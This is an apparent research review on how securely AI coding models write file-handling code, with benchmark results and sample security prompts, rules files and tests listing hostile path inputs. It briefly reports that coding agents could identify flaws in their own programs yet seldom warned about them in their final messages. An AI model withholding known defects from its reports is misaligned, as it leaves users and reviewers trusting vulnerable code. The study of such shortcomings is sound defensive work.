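Much of this comes from the choice of tasks. A CWEval solution is about ten lines long, while the tasks by Wu and colleagues remove an average of 155 to 4,120 lines, depending on how much the agent has to write. When they chose vulnerabilities from public records, they also favoured those with the largest fixes in the largest projects.

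But when Wu and colleagues asked for a larger part of the project for the same vulnerability, the share of secure programs stayed level or rose, even though more programs failed to work, so length alone isn't the explanation. They suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, which had already led a human programmer to the same mistake. An agent that writes the whole module can choose where the data goes and where to check it.

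Wu and colleagues examined 20 failures per model on tasks based on public vulnerabilities and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the flaw. The agents had no internet access, so they must have learned the code in training. This is good evidence for the copying explanation, but it also means that such benchmarks may overstate the danger for a new program unlike anything in the training data.

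The average pass rate also depends on which weaknesses are tested. Veracode's average combines two categories that models pass more than 80% of the time, SQL injection and cryptography, with two that they pass less than 20% of the time, cross-site scripting and log injection. The average would be about 86% for the first two alone and about 15% for the last two alone. Neither figure would measure how likely a file server is to lack a containment check.

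Studies also calculate their percentages from different totals. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a small October experiment, an agent wrote Flask programs for 28 BaxBench tasks without security guidance. Of the 24 programs that worked, 18 resisted the attacks, which is 75% of the working programs but 64% of the tasks.

Both percentages are legitimate, but the one based on working programs can be misleading when a study compares two methods. Bhuiyan and Çakar found that the method with the best security score among working programs often achieved it by breaking code that had previously worked. They recommend reporting the share of programs that are both functional and secure. However, this measure counts every failure equally, including those that produce no vulnerable code. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, for example, some of Claude Fable 5's failures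 happened because Anthropic's safety filter rejected the request.

The detection method can change a result just as much. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites an early benchmark in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of GitHub Copilot's code samples, while manual inspection of the same samples found it in 74%. Exploit tests avoid false alarms, but they miss flaws that their attacks don't trigger.

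Commercial interest can't be the main reason for the low scores, though it is also reasonable to suspect it, since Veracode, Checkmarx and Endor Labs all sell products that become more attractive if generated code is insecure. Wu and colleagues report joint rates of 16% to 25%, which are lower than the 24% to 36% in the study that Checkmarx funded. Alibaba sells models, so it has little to gain from a benchmark on which its own model does poorly.

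The CWEval path results are probably the closest match for someone about to ask for code that handles file names, because the CWEval tasks also call for a short piece of code. They suggest that, for most mid-2026 models, a working program has at least a 50% chance of being vulnerable. The path and file result by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to an agent working in a large existing project.

### A fair comparison with human code

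These rates do not show that models write less secure code than people do. The vulnerabilities in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues all come from existing software, much of it written by experienced developers. The vulnerable version of each project fails the security test by design, so the developers who wrote it would score zero, while the weakest model scored 16%.

That comparison is unfair to the developers, because the benchmark includes only their mistakes and not the paths they checked correctly. Comparing the model with the repaired version is unfair to the model, because the repair was written after someone had found and reported the flaw, while the model gets one attempt and no warning.

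A fair comparison would give people and models the same description, with no mention of security, and run the same hidden tests on the code that each wrote. It would choose tasks by what the software does, such as serving files or unpacking archives, rather than by where someone had previously made a mistake. It would also state how experienced the people were and how much time they had. Veracode's series has no human group, although according to the spring update, tracing data through a program is hard for people too.

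A company deciding whether to adopt a coding assistant can learn more by comparing developers who use one with developers who don't. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites an experiment that did this and found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The design is sound, but the experiment used an early assistant, so the result may not hold for current models. The false confidence may be the more lasting problem, because reviewers have less reason to look closely at code that works at the first attempt.

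Vulnerabilities in deployed software would show how many of these flaws reach the public. Wu and colleagues mention reports of agent-written programs that stored access keys in plain text or had broken login checks, and attackers exploited some of these programs. Neither weakness is a form of path traversal.

Tracing a particular flaw to a model is difficult. A CVE record doesn't normally identify who or what wrote the faulty line. A project's history may help if the coding agent signed the change, but developers can remove that signature, and code pasted from a chatbot never had one. A count based on signatures will therefore miss cases, and it can't give a rate unless someone also counts the signed code without vulnerabilities.

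## Writing an instruction that asks for the right check

The prompts behind those rates described what a program should do but didn't mention security. Adding a security instruction is easy, but the writer must decide how much of the check to spell out. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* found that models wrote vulnerable code more often as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent, which is a reason to be precise. Precision also helps with ordinary correctness. In *BaxBench*, models made significantly fewer mistakes when given a formal specification of a web service instead of a plain description.

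### The procedure

1. **List the untrusted inputs.** A download endpoint may have only one, the requested name. An upload has at least three: the file's contents, its name and its Content-Type header.
2. **Say where the program uses each one.** A name that becomes part of a path needs a containment check, while a name that appears on a web page needs escaping.
3. **State what is acceptable.** A model can't guess a 5 MB limit or know that the files are in subdirectories. Unusual but legitimate input belongs here too, so that the check doesn't reject it.
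4. **Name the check and where it must run.** For a path, that means on the server, after decoding and before the program opens the file. As GitHub (2022) explains, validation takes on a security role only on the server.
5. **Say how to fail.** The instruction should give the response and say that an error during the check also means refusal.
6. **Ask for tests that include hostile input.** GitHub warns that ordinary testing may never trigger a validation check unless someone writes tests for it.

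The fourth step is the hardest for someone who doesn't know the right check. They can have the model write the security prompt, as Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues did when they asked each model for a comprehensive prompt that would turn a model into "a secure coder". A model can supply general knowledge this way, but the user still has to supply the facts about the application in the first three steps.

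### One download request at three levels

The basic request is the download endpoint from earlier:

```text
Write a Flask endpoint, GET /download, that returns the file given by the
query parameter "name". The files are in /srv/files and its subdirectories.
```

A general security instruction adds one sentence:

```text
Follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.
```

A weakness-naming instruction is just as short:

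```text
Make sure the endpoint is not vulnerable to path traversal (CWE-22).
```

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the paper that introduced SusVibes, tests a general reminder and a version that adds guidance on the weakness. *SecureForge* tests a similar pair.

A check-specific instruction replaces the whole request:

```text
Write a Flask endpoint, GET /download, that returns the file given by the
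query parameter "name". The app runs on Python 3.13 on Linux.
```

1. "name" is untrusted. Use it only to select a file under the directory in
   app.config["FILES_DIR"]. Never take that directory from the request.
2. Accept relative paths such as 2025/report.pdf. Names may contain spaces,
   several dots and letters from any alphabet.
3. Flask has already decoded "name". Do not decode it again, and do not
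   remove or replace any characters.
4. On the server, before opening the file, resolve the base directory and the
   requested path with Path.resolve(strict=True). Check with is_relative_to
   that the resolved path is inside the resolved base directory, and check
   that it is a regular file.
5. Send the resolved path that you checked, not the original name.
6. If "name" is missing, a check fails, or resolving or opening the file
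   raises an error, return 404. Use the same response every time and do not
   include the path in it.
7. Write pytest tests with a temporary base directory and a file of random
   text outside it. Request an ordinary file and one in a subdirectory. Then
   request the outside file through "../", through its absolute path, through
   double-encoded dots and through a symbolic link. Also request a file in a
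   neighbouring directory whose name starts with the base directory's name.
   Every hostile request must return 404.
```

| Decision | General | Weakness-naming | Check-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attack to prevent | Model decides | Path traversal | Any path that leads outside |
| Reject a bad name or clean it | Model decides | Model decides | Reject |
| How to test the path | Model decides | Model decides | Resolve, then compare |
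| What to do about symbolic links | Model decides | Model decides | Follow them, refuse if outside |
| What happens after an error | Model decides | Model decides | 404 |
| Which attacks to test | Model decides | Model decides | Five listed requests |
| Who may download which file | Model decides | Model decides | Model decides |

Naming the weakness covers only the first row. A model could respond by deleting `../`, rejecting two dots or comparing path prefixes, and appear to comply. The long version doesn't cover the last row either. If the files are private, the instruction also needs a line about logins and ownership.

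The long instruction names the operating system because Windows has extra separators, drive letters and device names. Its first line tells the model to keep the base directory in the configuration, where tests can change it but visitors can't. The second and third lines tell the model not to use `secure_filename`, which would break paths with subdirectories, and not to decode the name twice.

The fourth line asks for the containment check. It names `is_relative_to` to rule out a prefix comparison, and `resolve` because `is_relative_to` alone does not resolve `..`. The fifth line prevents the program from checking one path and opening another. The sixth rules out an exception handler that lets the request through. The tests in the last line match known mistakes. For example, if the model compares prefixes anyway, the request for the neighbouring directory should expose the mistake. The two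 ordinary requests catch a check that refuses everything.

A check-specific instruction can also be short. If only trusted people can add files to the directory, this is enough to replace lines 3 to 5:

```text
Use Flask's send_from_directory with FILES_DIR. Do not build the path yourself.
```

This is the function that made watsonx's program safe in *Security of LLM-generated Code*.

There are two arguments against so much detail. First, a detailed instruction can be wrong for the code it is applied to. The two-dot rule that Akhoundali and colleagues gave GPT-4 is enough in their JavaScript servers but not in Python, where a model that follows it will write vulnerable code. Second, security instructions may distract the model from the main task. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* kept its prompts simple partly because more elaborate ones might make agents' code work less often. This risk is another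 reason to include ordinary requests in the tests.

A short instruction can still be ambiguous. The checklist that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tested contains both "Validate input" and an item about cleaning and sanitising it, so a model can comply by either rejecting a bad name or repairing it.

### An instruction for a PDF upload

The upload instruction needs more lines because the file's contents, name and size can each cause a different problem.

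```text
Write a Flask endpoint, POST /documents, that stores one PDF and returns its
ID as JSON. The app runs on Python 3.13 on Linux.
```

1. Require a login with the existing login_required decorator, and record the
   current user as the file's owner.
2. The form field "document" is untrusted, including its contents, filename
   and Content-Type. Run every check below on the server.
3. The file must be smaller than 5 MB (5,242,880 bytes). Set
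   MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH 64 KB higher, then measure the file itself.
4. The filename must end in .pdf, in upper or lower case. Ignore Content-Type.
5. The file must begin with the bytes %PDF-. Return to the start of the file
   before saving it.
6. Save the file in app.config["UPLOAD_DIR"], which the web server does not
   publish, under a name from secrets.token_hex(16). Never use the client's
   filename in a path. Keep its first 200 characters in the database as text.
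7. Set the status to "unchecked". Do not open, convert or serve the file.
   A separate process scans it.
8. If a check fails, return 400, or 413 if the file is too large. After any
   failure, leave no file and no database record behind.
9. Add no new packages and no other endpoints.
10. Write pytest tests. A valid PDF must arrive with every byte intact. A PDF
    named ../../report.pdf must be stored inside UPLOAD_DIR under a random
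    name. Reject a missing file, an empty file, a web page renamed to .pdf,
    a PDF named invoice.pdf.html and a file of exactly 5,242,880 bytes.
```

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only a known customer can use up storage, and a later download endpoint can check ownership. |
| 2 | The model might otherwise trust the header or put the checks in the web page. |
| 3 | "5 MB" can mean two different numbers of bytes. The outer limit stops a huge request early. It applies to the whole application, so an app with larger uploads elsewhere needs a different line. |
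| 4 | This catches honest mistakes. Content-Type adds nothing, since the sender chooses it. |
| 5 | This catches renamed files. Without the second sentence, the program may save a PDF that lacks its first five bytes. |
| 6 | A random name prevents traversal and overwriting, and the unpublished directory keeps the server from running the file. |
| 7 | Five bytes don't prove that a PDF is harmless. The line also stops the model from improvising a scanner. |
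| 8 | A file without a record would take up space that nobody can account for. |
| 9 | A model that reads several security requirements may add features nobody asked for. |
| 10 | The valid PDFs test that the endpoint works, and the rejected files test the limits in lines 3 to 5. |

OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* contains many of these rules in general form, including allowed extensions, application-generated filenames, and limits on size and name length. The Department for Education standard is stricter about names, requiring programs to ignore filename metadata and never pass it directly to system functions. The person writing the instruction still has to look up the 5 MB limit, the existing decorator and the directory, because neither document can supply them.

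### Where to put the instruction

Both samples belong in the request, since most of their lines concern one endpoint. But someone has to remember to write them.

An agent may also follow an instruction less reliably as a session gets longer. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, put a rule in a project's rules file that every function must begin with a certain comment, and ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The odds that the agent followed the rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. The decline was uneven and didn't appear in every task, and adding a comment is far simpler than checking a path. Still, the result is a reason to ask for file-handling code in a new session and include the instruction in that request.

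A system prompt suits a company that runs its own coding tool, because the instruction applies even when users forget about security. The person writing the prompt doesn't know whether the next user will ask for a file server or a colour scheme, so the prompt can contain only rules that hold everywhere, such as writing code that rejects a request when a check raises an error.

The position of an instruction can also matter when two of them conflict. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, gave nine model versions conflicting instructions in different places. Those in the system prompt, the project's rules file and the user's request generally prevailed over those in descriptions of tools and skills. (A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to need it.)

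A model may not follow an instruction, wherever it is placed. In the main test by Huang and colleagues, 12 models followed between 72% and 86% of rules on matters such as code style and workflow. Every model did worse on rules that opposed its usual behaviour, by 5.8 percentage points on average. A rule requiring the containment check is probably one of these harder rules for a model that normally leaves the check out.

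#### Rules files

A rules file applies the same instruction to every session in a project, provided the agent loads the file automatically. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents rarely looked up a repository's contribution rules on their own, so a security rule in a guide for human contributors may have no effect. File names differ between agents, but *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code has supported the widely shared name `AGENTS.md` since September 18.

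That survey found a median of 818 words of instructions per project. Studies disagree about whether length does harm. McMillan varied the file from 25 to 500 lines and found that length had no detectable effect on compliance, nor did the rule's position or a contradictory rule in a second file. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) warns that agents follow instructions less well as they accumulate. Both could be right, because McMillan measured one simple rule surrounded by other text, which is easier to follow than fifty rules that all apply to the same function. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* also found that recording the reason for a rule helped keep files shorter without reducing compliance, presumably because people can then tell when a rule is no longer needed.

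If an instruction file names a path-checking function that the project has since replaced, the agent may keep using the old function. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes this conflict in its title.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared rules files with 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories. Agents followed the measurable instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and never followed others, so it is worth checking the first few changes after adding a rule. Most rules files don't cover security. In a survey of 2,303 files that the paper cites, only 14.5% did.

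Insecure code already in a project can work against the instruction. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a web application in a project that already contained others, which they didn't need for the task. When the existing applications were insecure, the secure-and-correct rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than in an empty project. When they were secure, it was 4.4 points higher. Path traversal was among the three weaknesses that spread most. In C and C++ projects, where the agent had to work with the surrounding code, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings averaged 35.4 points.

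An instruction to follow the existing structure and style made this worse. For GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, the loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Compared with the style instruction, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones. Compared with no instruction at all, it helped some agents and not others. Sun and colleagues recommend fixing the old vulnerabilities before giving agents new tasks. Until that happens, a rules file can point the agent to safe code and away from the rest:

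```text
In Python code, open any path that includes user input with safe_open() in
app/files.py. Do not join such paths by hand.
Follow the project's layout and naming, but do not copy file handling from
app/legacy/.
```

The words "In Python code" matter in a project with several languages because an agent editing the JavaScript half can't use `safe_open()`. Claude Code can also read a separate rules file in a subdirectory when it works there, so each language can have its own rules.

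#### A second request

A review request comes after the code exists, so it can ask about specific lines. Sun and colleagues took C and C++ programs that contained the expected flaw and asked the agent that had written each one whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, even though the question didn't mention security. They seldom volunteered the information. The best of five models warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages, and three never did. (All the programs were flawed, so the result says nothing about false alarms.)

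For the download endpoint, the review can be more specific:

```text
Review the download endpoint for path traversal. For each place that opens a
file, show where the path comes from, which check it has passed and what
happens if that check raises an error. List any problems before you change
the code.
```

A review takes another round and may introduce new faults, so all the tests need to run again afterwards. It also can't replace the original instruction, because a reviewer that was never told about the 5 MB limit has no reason to flag a 50 MB one.

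### Published guides and rule sets

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes a guide with sample text for prompts and rules files. Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that the guide exists because bad prompts are more likely to lead to insecure results. The sample text in OpenSSF (2025) requires programs to check input "for expected format and length". This is a good reminder, but the model still has to decide what format and length to expect. For files, the sample advises the model to "use safe functions and check for errors" and gives examples about file permissions and temporary files. It does not mention path traversal anywhere.

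The guide's advice on using the sample may be more valuable than the sample itself, which covers topics from database queries to container images and Rust. OpenSSF tells readers to copy only the relevant parts, because a model may write unnecessary or even incorrect code to stop attacks that can't happen. Andročec found evidence of this in 400 generated web applications. A fixed paragraph of security requirements roughly doubled the number of packages the applications declared and often led agents to add login and session code to applications that had no users.

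OpenSSF also advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because in some experiments this did not help or made results worse. For reviews, it suggests asking the model to find problems in its answer and then, in a separate request, to fix them. OpenSSF says the guide's recommendations are based on expert opinion and the literature, and it reports no test of the sample text.

Cisco released Project CodeGuard, a larger set of rules for coding agents, as open source in October 2025 and later donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI. The advice on names in its *File Upload Security Guidelines* begins well: "Generate random filenames (UUID/GUID) instead of using user-supplied names." If an application must keep the user's names, the rule allows only letters, digits, hyphens, spaces and periods, and forbids consecutive periods. This prevents traversal in a simple upload because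 it excludes slashes, but it doesn't help with a download from subdirectories, where slashes are legitimate.

Project CodeGuard's *Input Validation & Injection Defense* gives the right order in its advice to "canonicalize encodings before validation". It also recommends the regex anchors `^` and `$` for matching complete strings, but in Python, patterns with these anchors still accept a final newline. Neither rule describes a containment check, so a project that serves files needs to add one.

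The upload rule also contains items that an agent can't carry out or has to interpret, such as manual review of files "when resources allow". Anyone adapting the rule should replace these items with specific decisions.

Cisco measured the effect of CodeGuard in Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, which compared two GPT-5 agents on 2,717 prompts. One agent could look up 22 of the rules. Static analysers reported 415 findings in the code written without the rules and 264 in the code written with them, a drop of 36%. Cisco developed the rules and wrote one of the three prompt sets to match them, though findings also fell on the two outside benchmarks. The static analysis results don't show how many programs gained a working containment check, and the comparison didn't test whether the code still worked.

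The agent in that experiment also had an instruction to look for relevant guidelines before writing. In normal use, CoSAI explains, some CodeGuard rules are always active and others are skills the agent loads when needed. The agent may not treat a plain request for a download endpoint as a security task, so it is safer to put the containment check in the rules that are always active.

The free rules from Secure Code Warrior, a security training company, instead deliberately avoid advice on particular languages and frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *Free AI coding security rules now available on GitHub*. They should therefore fit almost any project, but they can't include instructions as specific as choosing `fullmatch` over `match` or resolving a path before calling `is_relative_to`.

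## What security and validation instructions changed in experiments

Naming path traversal in the prompt prevented far more path traversal flaws than a general reminder to write secure code did. The best evidence comes from *BaxBench*, which ran the generated programs, tested whether they worked, and attacked them. Most of the other studies here counted suspected flaws in code without running it.

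### A general reminder and a named weakness

*BaxBench* combines 28 kinds of server program with 14 web frameworks in six languages, which makes 392 tasks. One program streams songs from a directory, another joins PDF files and a third runs a shopping cart. The model writes the whole application from a formal specification. Functional tests then send the application ordinary requests, and attacks designed by security experts test whether it can be exploited. Most attacks go through the web interface, so they work regardless of the language.

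The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 with three prompts. The first doesn't mention security. The second adds one sentence: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." The third, a weakness-naming instruction, also lists the weaknesses that the experts had linked to the task, with MITRE's description of each.

This is the share of working programs that were open to path traversal, among the tasks where the experts had tested for it:

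| Model | No reminder | General reminder | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 24% | 15% |
| o1 | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 31% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 34% | 20% | 3% |
| Codestral | 42% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 46% | 25% |

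The general reminder was nearly enough to prevent path flaws in code from the three reasoning models (R1, o3-mini and o1). It had little effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, but most of their path flaws disappeared once the prompt named the weakness, so these models were evidently able to write a defence they had been leaving out. A quarter of Llama's programs were still vulnerable, so naming the weakness isn't enough for some models.

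The researchers call the third prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to anticipate every weakness in the program. This objection is fair for a whole application but much weaker for path traversal alone, because anyone who asks for code that opens a file by name can add the words "path traversal" without being a security expert.

The song program is the closest match to the download endpoint discussed earlier. Without a reminder, 73% of its working versions were open to traversal, compared with 53% with the general reminder and 8% when the prompt named the weaknesses. For an image-sharing program, the rates in the same order were 44%, 33% and 31%, so naming the weaknesses lowered the rate only slightly more than the general reminder did. The rates also differed by framework, at 33%, 23% and 3% for Flask programs and 79%, 80% and 22% for programs in Actix, a Rust framework.

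Results for improper input validation were much weaker. Only two of the 28 programs had attacks for it. In a recipe site the rates were 28%, 29% and 22%, and in the shopping cart 10%, 6% and 7%. The third prompt included MITRE's definition of CWE-20, which requires a program to check that input has the right properties. It can't tell a model what those properties are for a recipe or an order. (For o1 and o3-mini the rate even rose to 40% with the weaknesses named, but each wrote only one program per task, so that figure comes from a handful of programs.)

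Security instructions also did little to fix missing limits. In a program that extracts text from zip files, 83% of the working versions let an attacker exhaust the server's resources, and 78% still did when the prompt named that weakness. The prompt gave no maximum size, so the model had to choose one. Log injection, by contrast, fell from 100% to 32% in the logging program. The usual fix is to remove or escape line breaks, which requires no information about the application.

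### Programs that stopped working

Rates among working programs leave out the programs that the security instruction broke. In this table, the first figure in each pair is the share of all programs that worked, and the second is the secure-and-correct rate:

| Model | No reminder | General reminder | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% / 34% | 48% / 36% | 43% / 38% |
| GPT-4o | 45% / 22% | 42% / 23% | 38% / 30% |
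| DeepSeek V3 | 40% / 19% | 39% / 21% | 39% / 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% / 9% | 20% / 9% | 18% / 12% |

When the prompt named the weaknesses, the share of Claude's working programs that attackers could exploit fell from 39% to 12%. But the share of programs that worked also fell by 13 percentage points, so the share that were both secure and correct rose by only 4 points. For DeepSeek V3, the secure-and-correct share rose by 9 points and the working share fell by one. *BaxBench* reports that reasoning models also lost much less functionality than the others.

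A broken program is still preferable to one that works but is vulnerable, because an ordinary functional test reveals the breakage but not the vulnerability. But a developer who sees only the security score might expect far more usable code than the instruction produces.

Security code gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes. Secure solutions were about 5% longer on average, and 10% longer in Express, a JavaScript framework. The researchers read 20 of o1's failed programs and found mostly mundane errors, such as wrong response codes and formats. A new security check could also cause a program to fail a functional test if it returns the wrong response code when rejecting a request.

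Running the model as an agent helped somewhat, but only when the prompt named the weaknesses. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on 351 of the tasks. Without a reminder, 32% of the agent's programs were both secure and correct, compared with 33% for the model alone. With the weaknesses named, the rates were 39% for the agent and 35% for the model alone. That instruction still reduced the agent's share of working programs from 60% to 46%.

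### Bad examples, checklists and self-written prompts

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared more kinds of instruction, but they measured the results with static analysis. They used ten half-written programs, each in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small DeepSeek R1 model completed every version ten times without security instructions, producing 2,000 programs.

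Between 40% and 90% of these baseline programs had at least one weakness, depending on the model and language. CWE-20 made up 44.3% of the findings in JavaScript and 42.7% in Java. Path traversal made up 33.2% in Go, 16.8% in Python and 3.5% in Java. These shares of findings count each weakness once per scenario, so they don't measure how many programs had a path flaw.

The researchers then tried three prompts:

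- **A bad example.** The prompt contained an insecure program that the model had written, with the instruction "Do not generate code like the below."
- **A checklist.** It asked for code without security issues and listed seven rules, including "Validate input", sanitising all input and preventing cross-site scripting. None of the seven mentions file paths. The researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, though the wording they print asks for no reasoning steps.
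- **A self-written prompt.** Each model first wrote a comprehensive prompt for secure coding, and the researchers added it to the request. The five models therefore worked from five different instructions.

They also fine-tuned four of the models, which means training them further, on secure examples.

The researchers scored each finding using CodeQL's severity for that weakness, from 0 to 10. Command injection, for example, scores 9.8, and an error message that reveals internal details scores 5.4. They added up the scores and calculated how far the total fell. The first two columns below give the range across the models, and the last gives an average calculated from the study's figures for each model.

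| Method | Fall in total severity | Fall in programs with any weakness | Scenarios with a new kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad example | 8.5–34% | 4–23% | 20% |
| Checklist | 40–50% | 28–43% | 23% |
| Self-written prompt | 53–69% | 40–54% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 76–83% | 63–68% | 11% |

Severity fell more than the number of flawed programs because the instructions often removed a serious weakness and left, or added, a milder one. These reductions are relative to the baseline, so a large one can still leave many flawed programs. GPT-5's self-written prompt cut the number of flawed JavaScript programs by 49%, but about 46% of the programs still had a weakness. For o4-mini in Java, the reduction was only 3%, and about 71% of the programs remained flawed. Results were much better in Python, where GPT-4.1's share of flawed programs fell from 81% to about 19%.

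Fine-tuning has the best results in the table (76–83%), but the training examples were secure completions of the same ten scenarios used in the test. A model could do well by learning those answers, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

The researchers suggest that the bad example may have done so poorly because it showed the model the insecure pattern again. It also labeled the code insecure without explaining why, so for a greeting page open to cross-site scripting, the model had to infer that the username needed escaping.

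The bad example did poorly on path traversal in all four languages, and the self-written prompt did poorly on it for GPT-4.1. None of the three prompts cut CWE-20 findings by more than half, but all of them did well on SQL injection, where the self-written prompt removed every finding. This difference fits the idea that models handle a weakness best when it has one standard fix, though part of it may come from how the study detected CWE-20.

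### Safe code that counted as flawed

One of the study's examples of CWE-20 is a JavaScript login handler. The flagged line passes the username to the database through a parameterised query, which is the recommended protection against SQL injection. A Java example that removes an e-mail address from a mailing list has the same problem. Its flagged line, `stmt.setString(1, email)`, fills in the value of a parameterised query.

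Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues describe most of these findings as "Untrusted Data to External API". The test apparently flags outside data that reaches a library function, even when the function handles it safely. If so, code that followed every rule on the checklist could still get a CWE-20 finding each time it used a database, and no prompt could bring the count close to zero.

The JavaScript finding has some basis. A JSON request can supply an object where the program expects text, and Node's `mysql` library by default expands an object into a piece of SQL. Checking that the username is text would be sensible. But `setString` in Java always sends text, so the second example has no comparable danger.

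The first author inspected all the programs by hand to exclude false alarms, but evidently accepted both of these lines as vulnerable.

There is a similar doubt about path traversal in a Go example, the PDF upload handler that never checks the file type. The study marks it as CWE-22 because it builds the path with `filepath.Join("./uploads", header.Filename)`. In many languages this would be a clear traversal, but Go's upload parser, from version 1.17 on, should strip the directories from the name first. An attacker who sends `../../app.conf` would then only create `uploads/app.conf`. The handler could still overwrite another user's file, but it couldn't write outside the directory.

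Sending the handler one hostile upload would settle the question, but the study didn't run any of the programs. This affects more than one example because path traversal was the largest category in Go and appeared most often in the upload scenario. The researchers also wrote a text-matching script to find path flaws in Go that CodeQL didn't report, but some of the code the script flagged may have been safe. If so, a model that responded to the security prompt by adding a redundant call to strip the directories would have been counted as fixing a flaw that didn't exist.

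*BaxBench* compared static analysis with real attacks on 237 working programs written by o1. Snyk Code, a commercial analyser, missed 64 programs that the attacks had exploited. It also flagged 25 that the attacks had not exploited, and 16 of those were false alarms.

### New flaws from the added checks

Validation code can itself be vulnerable. In the tests by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, all five models introduced slow regular expressions (CWE-1333) when they tried to make code secure. Without security instructions, only GPT-5 wrote any. The slow patterns typically appeared where the original program lacked validation or escaping.

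Other code that the models added also introduced weaknesses. With its self-written prompt, DeepSeek most often introduced log injection, because it added log entries containing unescaped user input. Gemini most often introduced error messages that reveal internal details. For the other four models, the most common new weakness was CWE-20, though some of those findings may have arisen only because the longer programs passed input to more library functions.

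The checklist introduced new kinds of weakness most often, in 23% of the combinations of scenario and language. In most cases the new flaw was less serious than those in the original code. Replacing a path traversal with a slow regex is usually an improvement, since an outsider can no longer read files, but the server may now be easy to stall. An instruction to use `isprintable` and a length limit, as in the print shop's endpoint, avoids this risk because neither check needs a regex.

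### Counting fixes and regressions

An instruction can also make an otherwise secure program vulnerable. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tried to count these regressions separately from the fixes. They wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times each.

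One prompt in each pair contained a common risk because it was vague, left out where the program would run, or included an insecure request, such as turning off certificate checks. The other prompt added security guidance. Human reviewers, with help from static analysers and GPT-5, then labelled each program secure or vulnerable.

More than 56% of every model's programs were vulnerable with the risky prompts. The guidance reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% for the model that improved least and 45% for the one that improved most. Requests that conflicted with security were the hardest to improve. For these, up to 19% of the pairs went from secure to vulnerable, and the net gain (the share of fixes minus the share of regressions) fell to 0.12, which is a drop of 12 percentage points in the vulnerability rate.

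Chance could produce the 19%, because each pair compares two separately generated programs and the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. If a model wrote secure code half the time, with or without the guidance, about a quarter of the pairs would go from secure to vulnerable and another quarter from vulnerable to secure.

The same calculation applies to the reported figures if they all describe the same programs. Without guidance, 52% of the programs in this group were vulnerable and 48% were secure. A 12-point gain leaves 40% vulnerable with guidance. If the two programs in each pair were unrelated, 48% of 40%, or about 19%, of the pairs would go from secure to vulnerable by chance and count as regressions. The experiment therefore can't show that the guidance made any particular program worse. The net gain is more trustworthy because random changes in both directions cancel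 out.

Some of the net gain may come from asking for a different program, because Ma and colleagues reworded the conflicting requests to agree with secure practice. In their printed example of a vague request, the baseline already appears to ask for secure code, and the second version adds a list of Python risks such as command injection. That pair would compare a general instruction with one that names specific weaknesses. They didn't report separate figures for file paths or input checks, or test whether the programs worked.

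### Six levels of detail

Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, tested whether more detailed instructions give steadily better results. The study comes from IOActive, a security consultancy. Nine models answered 730 coding requests at six levels of security guidance, and automatic detectors searched the code for vulnerabilities. Higher scores are better:

| Guidance | Average of the nine models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o Mini | CodeLlama 34B |
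|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| "Write secure code" | 55.2% | 61.7% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| Brief mention of the threat | 56.0% | 59.9% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| Detailed principles | 56.8% | 60.5% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| Examples of secure and insecure code | 58.5% | 61.8% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Model reviews and fixes its own code | 57.0% | 61.4% | 54.2% | 53.6% |

Flood had expected each level of guidance to improve on the last, but the results contradicted this. "Write secure code" was the worst option for five of the nine models. Only the two Claude models scored higher at every level than with no guidance. Code examples had the best average, but it was only 1.5 points above no guidance.

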